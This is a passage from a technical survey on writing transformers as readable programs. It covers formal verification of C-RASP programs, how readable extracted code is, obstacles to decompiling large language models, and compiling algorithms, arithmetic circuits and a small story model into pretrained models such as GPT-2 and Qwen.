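C-RASP programs, which work by counting earlier positions, allow a different kind of check. In Jiang and colleagues' translation into Lustre, a program reads an endless stream of inputs and updates its variables at every step. A C-RASP count becomes a running total:

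```
is_open = if input = "(" then 1 else 0
opens   = is_open -> (pre(opens) + is_open)
```

Here `pre(opens)` is the previous value of `opens`, and the arrow means "use the left side at the first step and the right side afterwards". Because a stream never ends, the translation marks the end of the string and fills the rest of the stream with a padding symbol.

An existing tool called Kind2 then checks whether a condition holds at every step of every possible stream. Depending on the condition, it can show that a program accepts every string, that two programs accept the same strings, or that one program accepts only strings the other also accepts. If the condition doesn't hold, Kind2 returns a string for which it fails.

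A proof can cover strings of every length by induction. Suppose one program counts opening and closing brackets separately and another keeps only the difference. The second program's value matches the difference between the first program's counts at the first position, and if it matches at one position, it matches at the next. The programs therefore agree on strings of any length. This method cannot always succeed, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of C-RASP programs whether they agree on all strings.

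To find a C-RASP program from examples, the user of Jiang and colleagues' software sets the number of rules and the largest constant. The search then changes one rule at a time and scores each program $P$ by

$$E(P) = 1000 \cdot \text{errors} + 200 \cdot \text{unused rules} + 100 \cdot \text{size}.$$

The search keeps a change that lowers the score or leaves it the same. If a change raises the score by $\Delta$, the search keeps it with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where $T$ is a temperature that mostly falls over time. This method, simulated annealing, is meant to let a search escape from dead ends. But at the published starting temperature of 1, the search would keep even the smallest increase in size with a probability of only $e^{-100}$, so in practice it should accept almost only improvements and ties.

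Given 1,000 examples of up to 100 letters, split between training and testing, the search got everything right on 13 of 18 languages, in at most 90 seconds each. On four languages that C-RASP cannot express, its best training accuracy was 83 percent, on parity. Some of its failures are odd, such as reaching only 93 percent on "contains at least one a", about the simplest language in the collection.

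Combining the search with the checker can turn nearly correct programs into provably correct ones. In one application, the user supplies a correct program and wants a smaller equivalent. The search proposes a candidate, Kind2 looks for a string on which the two programs differ, and any such string becomes a new example for the search. For balanced brackets, the search alone had reached 99.5 percent accuracy on test strings. With the checker, it found a provably equivalent program after 21 rounds and about 70 seconds. The combined method succeeded for 15 of the 18 languages within the five-minute limit. It succeeded for 11 in a harder version, where the program must fit labelled examples and accept only strings that a given partial specification allows.

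These programs have the correctness guarantee that most Transformer Programs lack, but they don't explain any trained transformer, because the search doesn't use a model's weights. Jiang and colleagues offer the programs as readable substitutes for transformers. That makes sense for a user who needs a reliable recogniser, but not for one who wants to know how an existing model works.

Proofs also depend on the specification being right. Several of the short programs in the paper's appendix don't match their descriptions. The "majority" program, for example, is supposed to accept strings with at least as many a's as b's, but its last line tests whether the number of a's is at most the number of b's. Kind2 could still prove another program equivalent to this faulty version. A person can spot the mistake in seconds because the program has only a few lines, so readable code is useful even when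 a formal check is available.

### What makes code readable?

The most obvious factor is length, which software can reduce to some extent. Friedman and colleagues' program for Dyck-1 had 9,975 lines when first extracted. Merging and deleting branches cut it to 892 lines without changing what it computes.

Variable names also help, but the extraction can supply only some of them. It can label a variable as holding a bracket or a letter if the values come straight from the input. The output of an MLP is a number between 0 and $k-1$, whose meaning depends on training. In one double histogram program, an MLP reads how often a token occurs and returns 4 if the count is 0 or 1, and 0 otherwise. Any two numbers would have worked equally well. A reader has to check the classifier weights to learn that the 4 makes answers above 1 more likely.

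A reader may learn very little from a lookup table, even when it is fully explicit. Lee and colleagues' hand-written program for the most-frequent task counts each token, finds where it first occurs, and looks up the answer in a table. That description explains the program better than the table itself, which would have roughly 260,000 entries for eight positions and six symbols.

The hardest programs to read are those that reach an answer by adding up many small scores. Lee and colleagues inspected two programs for the most-frequent task, with 2,145 and 2,022 lines and 96 attention heads and MLPs each. On 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the answer should be 4, 3, 1, but the first program returns 4, 4, 1. The researchers traced the error to a head that correctly counts four 4s:

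| Contribution at the second output position | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything else | 15.89 | 15.80 |
| Count of the 4s | −8.58 | −1.45 |
| Total | 7.31 | 14.35 |

Without this contribution, the right answer would score highest by a small margin. The second program, trained on more data with more ties, returns 4, 1, 1 instead. In that program, a correct count of the 3s lowers the score of the answer 3 and raises the score of the answer 1.

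Each step of these explanations is clear, but they cover only one position of one input. The same count also feeds into later operations, so subtracting its direct contribution doesn't show what would happen without it. Lee and colleagues say they did not recover the full ranking algorithm of either program. Friedman and colleagues had anticipated this, suggesting that readers treat a complex program as "a collection of individually interpretable feature functions, rather than a single interpretable algorithm". That is a much weaker kind of understanding than one might expect from the word "program", because someone who knows what all 96 parts do may still be unable to predict the output without running the code.

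A shorter program may be clearer partly because the extraction leaves things out. Zhang and colleagues replace small networks with formulas, and they treat attention heads that fit neither of their two patterns as noise, after checking that these heads don't affect the final programs. Huang and colleagues extracted a sorting program of a few lines from an ordinary transformer. In it, attention favours the smallest number above the current one, and an MLP then picks that number out. This program is far easier to understand than Friedman and colleagues' 300-line sorter, but no standard operation matched the MLP, so the account of what the MLP does is based on a dozen sample inputs.

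All these judgments about readability come from people who built or analysed the programs. A proper test would give the code to outside readers and ask them to predict outputs, find a planted error or say what the program does on longer inputs. No one seems to have run such a test with human readers or measured how well language models can read these programs. Lee and colleagues acknowledge using generative AI tools to help analyse and interpret their results, but did not measure how accurately the tools read the code.

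Proof length is an indirect measure of understanding. Anyone can prove that a histogram model is correct by running it on all 335,922 inputs, without knowing how it works. A shorter proof has to use knowledge of the mechanism. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested this idea on small transformers trained to find the largest of several numbers, and found preliminary evidence that knowing more about the mechanism gives shorter proofs of a minimum accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it scores faithfulness and simplicity separately. A tight bound on accuracy indicates that an explanation is faithful, and a short proof indicates that it is simple. The models in the 2024 experiments had only one attention layer and no MLPs, but small irregularities in their weights were still a serious obstacle, because a worst-case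 proof has to assume that the resulting errors all add up.

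## Can these languages reach large language models?

Huang and colleagues decompiled transformers with at most four layers, each trained on one task with a small alphabet. Large language models have dozens of layers and vocabularies of 100,000 tokens or more, and are trained on text about almost every subject. Nobody has translated a large language model into a program. Researchers have made more progress writing programs into such models. In 2025 and 2026, they put algorithms, arithmetic circuits and a second language model into the weights of pretrained models.

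### What makes a language model hard to translate

The most obvious obstacle is size. A D-RASP matrix that compares two tokens has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Qwen3.5-4B, an open model from Alibaba, has a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens (Sah 2026, *A CPU Inside an LLM*), so such a matrix would have about 62 billion entries. The number of variables also grows with every layer. If it grew tenfold with each layer, as in Huang and colleagues' four-layer example, a 32-layer model would have $2 \times 10^{32}$ variables. Their pipeline wouldn't have to list them all, but they have only tried it on small models.

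D-RASP avoids the problem of superposition by following paths through the network instead of reading the coordinates of the residual stream. This works as long as each variable can be expressed in terms of tokens or positions. Huang and colleagues never saw it fail, but they say it could when an MLP's output passes through attention into another MLP. Such paths would probably be very common in a language model with dozens of MLPs. Variables that couldn't be expressed in tokens or positions would be vectors in the model's own coordinates, and someone would have to find the features packed into them before they could be interpreted.

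Normalisation is a problem because decompiling requires replacing its divisor with a constant. Many current models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. Sah cites evidence that the resulting scale varies more than 250-fold between tokens. A constant would approximate this scale poorly, so these models might first need retraining, as GPT-2 did when Baroni and colleagues removed its normalisation.

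GPT-2 adds a position vector to the residual stream, and D-RASP can separate it from the token vector. Most newer models use rotary position encodings (RoPE), which rotate each query and key by angles proportional to its position. The score between the tokens at positions $i$ and $s$ becomes

$$t_i^\top E^\top Q^\top R_{s-i}\, K E\, t_s ,$$

where $R_{s-i}$ is the rotation for the distance between them. One table of token pairs turns into a different table for every distance. Huang and colleagues chose GPT-2's kind of encoding because the theory of length generalization is best developed for it. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) objects that most proofs of what transformers can do assume idealised parts, such as hard attention or purpose-built position encodings. It instead studies the heads that form during training in models with RoPE.

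Newer models also have gated MLPs, which compute

$$W_{\text{down}}\big(\phi(W_{\text{gate}} z) \odot (W_{\text{up}} z)\big).$$

Here $\phi$ is a smooth function similar to ReLU, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Huang and colleagues made most of their MLPs readable by splitting each into a sum of single-input functions. A product such as $xy$ can't be split this way, so the method will probably work less often on gated MLPs.

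The last obstacle is stored knowledge, which would remain even if the architecture were simple. No short algorithm produces the capital of France, so a model that names it must have stored it. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (Ok and Lee, 2026) gives an idea of what stored knowledge looks like when written out. In its experiment, three language models were each given ten sample science questions and asked to build a question-answering system by writing its weights directly, with no training. When the models could choose the design, all three wrote a table of facts and a fixed procedure for searching it.

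One of these tables, written by Claude Opus 5.5, had 4,288 rows, including "Hollow bones make birds light so they can fly". The system got 50.8 percent of four-option questions right, and 49.1 percent when it used only the best-matching fact for each option. A pretrained model with 0.8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on such questions, got 82.1 percent. The search procedure is a short program, but nearly all the performance comes from the table. A table with everything a language model knows would be far longer. When Claude wrote the same facts into a transformer, that transformer did worse than a keyword search through the sentences. Ok and Lee think that facts stored as dense vectors interfere with one another.

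### Programs for parts of a language model

Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model is a simple RASP program, because its training data are so varied, but they think it plausible that such a model contains short programs for individual tasks. Their main evidence is the induction head, which exists in real language models and does the same thing as the copying program they extracted. They left the search for other examples to future work.

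In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) tried to describe parts of pretrained models as code. They recorded the attention patterns of heads in GPT-2, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B and gave a summary of them to a language model, which wrote Python programs to predict each pattern from the text alone. The researchers kept the programs that did best on new text. Fewer than 1,000 programs covered the heads of all three models. On simple children's stories, the median overlap between predicted and real patterns was as high as 70 percent.

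They then replaced the attention patterns of a quarter of the heads with the programs' predictions. In the best case, this raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 16 percent on average, and the models kept their performance on several question-answering tests. This is progress on pretrained models, but it is far from decompiling them, because the programs cover only attention patterns. The replaced heads were also those the programs fitted best, and a program that predicts a head's pattern may compute it quite differently.

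### Training a RASP program into GPT-2

Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, went in the other direction. They wrote RASP programs for three tasks, compiled them with Tracr, and trained GPT-2-large to carry the compiled model's variables in its own residual stream. The loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\Big(1 - \cos\big(W h_i,\; h_i^{\text{compiled}}\big)\Big).$$

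The first term rewards correct answers, and the second keeps GPT-2's predictions on ordinary web text close to what they were. In the third, $h_i$ is GPT-2's residual stream after layer $i$, $k$ is the number of layers in the compiled model, and $W$ is a learned matrix that translates from one stream to the other. The term is small when the translated vector points the same way as the compiled one.

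GPT-2 could still satisfy that term while computing its answers some other way. To discourage this, Vergara-Browne and Soto split the stream after layer $k$ into the part that $W$ reads and the rest, then swapped the rest with that of another training example. During training, the answer therefore had to pass through the part that $W$ reads.

| Task | Example | Injected program (%) | Ordinary fine-tuning (%) |
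|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets, each type balanced separately | [(]) > Yes | 99.9 | 100 |
| Addition | 211 + 123 = 334 | 95.0 | 99.7 |
| Counting x's | x y x x y > 3 | 99.2 | 99.8 |

The injection did little harm to the rest of the model. Perplexity on Shakespeare rose from 569.7 to at most 572.4. The injection didn't improve accuracy on the tasks, so the case for it depends on whether people can read the result.

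On familiar inputs, they can. Multiplying the stream by $W$ and taking the largest entry in each variable's block gives the variable's value. For the question whether "[(])" is correctly matched, GPT-2's stream decodes as follows:

| Variable | [ | ( | ] | ) | final colon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square brackets, opened minus closed | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Round brackets, opened minus closed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
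| Balanced so far | F | F | F | T | T |
| Answer | F | F | F | F | T |

The program gives its answer only at the colon, where GPT-2 has to write "Yes". One entry in the full table wrongly decodes the colon's position as 16 instead of 14, but the algorithm doesn't use that variable. Vergara-Browne and Soto also added noise to the stream. On the bracket task, noise in the directions of the program's variables did much more damage than noise in random directions, so the model relies on that part of the stream.

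Tests on unfamiliar inputs show that this isn't the same as running the program.

| Unfamiliar input | Would the RASP program succeed? | Injected (%) | Fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets with the last one missing | yes | 96.6 | 75.3 |
| Brackets including a new type, < > | no | 99.1 | 84.3 |
| Sums like 299 + 1, with a carry through every digit | yes | 47.8 | 49.1 |
| Counting when every letter is an x | yes | 21.9 | 33.3 |
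| Counting with every y changed to z | yes | 4.6 | 3.0 |

The counting program ignores every letter except x, so changing y to z should make no difference, yet accuracy fell from 99 to under 5 percent. The model reached 99.1 percent with the new bracket type, but it can't have done so by following the bracket program exactly, because that program has no variable for the new type. Vergara-Browne and Soto conclude that the model stops representing the program's variables once inputs differ too much from its training data.

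### Computers built from transformer layers

If training loosens the link between program and model, one can calculate the weights instead, as Tracr does. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) showed that a transformer with calculated weights can work as a general-purpose computer. The input holds both the program's instructions and its memory, so the same weights can run any program. A fixed number of layers carries out an instruction, writes the result to memory and updates the program counter, which records the next instruction to run. The output then goes back in as input.

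The instructions can be very simple. *Loom* (2026), a later design, cites a transformer of fixed depth that runs SUBLEQ, a language whose only instruction subtracts one memory cell from another and jumps to a different place in the program if the result is zero or less. With enough memory, that instruction is enough for any computation.

*Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) describes a small looped transformer that evaluates Boolean expressions by applying one block 10 times. Each pass carries a result one position to the right. The model represents positions as angles 30 degrees apart. The query is the current angle turned back by one step and multiplied by 200, so the previous position scores 200 and its neighbours score $200 \cos 30° \approx 173$. Each neighbour therefore gets only about $e^{-27}$ times as much weight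 as the previous position. The angles repeat after 12 positions, so the design only suits short expressions.

In March 2026 the company Percepta published a transformer that runs WebAssembly, a low-level code format that ordinary programs can be compiled into. In *Can LLMs Be Computers?*, Tzamos (2026) writes that language models can solve research-level mathematics but struggle with long, simple calculations, and presents the transformer as a way to make them as reliable as computers. According to *Loom*, the transformer has seven layers, a residual stream of 36 dimensions and 18 heads with two dimensions each. It takes the program as input tokens and, rather than looping, writes out each step of the execution as further tokens.

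Such a record soon gets very long, and an ordinary head compares each new token with all the earlier ones. Two-dimensional keys can be treated as points in a plane, where the best match for any query is always a corner of the outline around them. After $t$ tokens, a search can find that corner in about $\log t$ steps, so a million tokens require roughly 20 comparisons instead of a million. This method requires attention that picks the best match, and heads far narrower than those of a normal language model. As Sah points out, Percepta's system is also a dedicated machine, not part of a model that can hold a conversation.

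Constructions like these often need more numerical precision than real models have. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, proved that softmax transformers can simulate Turing machines even with heavy rounding, if depth and width grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. They first build a hard-attention version that stores only −1, 0 and 1 and keeps its attention scores far enough apart that switching to softmax and rounding the numbers cannot change the outcome. By their estimate, the 16-bit format bfloat16 is enough for contexts of up to about $10^{38}$ tokens. Their construction gets its position information from RoPE but leaves out normalisation.

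### One language model inside another

Also in 2026, Divyansh Agrawal built Qwenputer, which adds layers to the pretrained model Qwen3.5-4B. These layers act as a 32-bit RISC-V processor, a standard open design. His QwenPU adds a unit for vector arithmetic. The processor can run a tiny story-writing language model as a C program, but it is slow because each token Qwen processes advances it only a little. Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *LM²*, put the number of Qwen tokens needed at about 25,000 for each character of the story.

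Chawla and Dhiman got this down to one by compiling a story-writing network directly into added layers, without a processor in between. Their host is Qwen3.5-0.8B. The construction goes as follows:

1. They train a small network to predict the next of 64 characters, using only restricted arithmetic. Each hidden neuron adds up small whole numbers and outputs 1 if the sum $z$ reaches a threshold $\theta$, and 0 otherwise. This matters because Qwen calculates in bfloat16, which stores every whole number up to 256 exactly but can't store 257.
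2. The compiler turns each neuron into two ReLU units, using $[z \ge \theta] = \mathrm{ReLU}(z - \theta + 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z - \theta)$. With a threshold of 5, a sum of 4 gives 0 − 0 = 0, a sum of 5 gives 1 − 0 = 1, and a sum of 9 gives 5 − 4 = 1. A whole hidden layer fits into a single MLP.
3. The network sees the last 16 characters and eight memories. Each memory looks up which character came next the last time the same few characters occurred, much like an induction head. The compiler stores these memories in Qwen's recurrent layers, which carry a running state along the text.
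4. To choose a character, the circuit compares the scores of all 2,016 pairs and picks the one that beats the other 63. A fixed table of small random-looking adjustments keeps the story from repeating itself.
5. The finished circuit takes up 40 layers, placed before Qwen's own 24. Story characters are new tokens in the vocabulary. On these tokens a flag silences Qwen's layers, and on ordinary text the circuit outputs zero.

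A program outside the model uses Qwen to check whether a message requests a story and, if so, switches to the circuit. It routed 56 of 60 test messages correctly. In one of the errors, it sent a question about the history of the Eiffel Tower to the story generator.

In test runs of 300 characters, the circuit produced exactly the same text as the small network did when run separately. The network is weak. It predicts 76 percent of characters correctly, and within a few sentences its stories become inconsistent about who is in them. It needs 1.145 bits to encode each character of new text, against 0.894 for the model that runs on QwenPU.

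Adding the circuit barely changed the host model's predictions. Over 16 prompts, the average KL divergence between its old and new predictions was 0.00067, and 15 of the 16 continuations were identical for 32 tokens. In a version with the larger Qwen3.5-4B, only 11 were identical. The main drawback is storage, because the circuit widens the residual stream from 1,024 to 5,632 dimensions. The file takes 18.1 GB, about 11 times what 0.8 billion parameters need at two bytes each. Chawla and Dhiman don't claim that this is better than running a small model alongside the large one.

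### Arithmetic circuits that survive normalisation

The circuits that Sah inserted into IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Qwen3.5-4B add, subtract and multiply whole numbers of up to six digits. Sah calculated all the circuits' weights without any training. Despite the paper's title, the circuits are closer to a calculator than a CPU, because they don't run stored programs. They have to work with normalisation, gated MLPs and rotary encodings, which Tracr's models lack.

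To deal with normalisation, the circuit stores a reference number $r$ next to each value $v$. Normalisation multiplies both by the same unknown factor, so their ratio survives. A 7 stored beside a 1 may come out as 0.7 and 0.1 or as 21 and 3, but the ratio is still 7. A gated MLP can multiply but has no operation for division, so Sah uses the identity

$$\frac{12}{\pi^2}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \mathrm{SiLU}(-e^u r)\,(-e^u v)\,du = \frac{v}{r},$$

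where SiLU is the gate function in these models. A row of hidden units approximates the integral, each covering one value of $u$. Changing the unknown factor only shifts the curve sideways along the row, and its area stays the same.

The circuit also needs space in the residual stream, and there was none to spare in the pretrained models. When Sah cleared the least-used directions in Granite, perplexity rose from 14.3 to 1,743. He therefore widened the stream from 2,560 to 3,700 dimensions and rescaled the normalisation to compensate. Without the rescaling, perplexity on another set of texts nearly doubled.

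| | Granite 4.2 3B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic before (%) | 15.7 | 47.3 |
| Arithmetic after (%) | 97.1 | 99.5 |
| School maths problems before (%) | 73.2 | 75.6 |
| School maths problems after (%) | 74.2 | 76.4 |
| Perplexity before and after | 14.30, 14.30 | 9.47, 9.47 |

Fine-tuning on 12,800 examples did much worse. In a separate comparison, fine-tuning raised Granite's accuracy from 24.7 to 42.2 percent and lowered Qwen's from 73.7 to 61.7 percent. The circuits depend on how a sum is written. For example, neither model's circuit responds to "888+-25=". The circuits stayed inactive on all 11,134 texts that should not have triggered them.

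### One known part in an unknown model

Lindner and colleagues expected that nobody would ever compile a full-scale language model. These insertions don't contradict that, because they make only one part of a large model known by construction. Vergara-Browne and Soto didn't test interpretability methods on such parts, but they suggest doing so, since a tool for finding circuits could then be scored against a known answer in a real language model.

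The exact insertions would make the circuits rather easy to find. Sah's circuits occupy their own dimensions, and Chawla and Dhiman's circuit runs while the host's layers are inactive, so finding either is weak evidence that a method could find a circuit that shares its dimensions and layers with the rest of the model. Tracr-Injection is more realistic because it blends the program into GPT-2's existing dimensions, but the correct description of the resulting circuit is then no longer certain. Compiled toy models and the trained models in InterpBench involve the same trade-off between certainty and realism.

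An exact component also isn't necessarily understandable. Chawla and Dhiman can reproduce every operation of their story generator, but it has 5.7 million learned weights, and nobody has explained how it selects a character. Sah's circuits can be explained because he designed each step.

Even a fully understood part can have unexpected effects on the rest of a model. An early version of Sah's circuit wrote its answers in Granite one digit at a time, although Granite normally groups up to three digits into a token. Accuracy on 60 school maths problems fell from 68 to 37 percent. In 18 of the 19 problems that Granite newly got wrong, the circuit had calculated correctly but Granite had misread the digits. Writing the digits in Granite's usual groups fixed this. The working circuit still doesn't explain how Qwen got 47 percent of the sums right without it.
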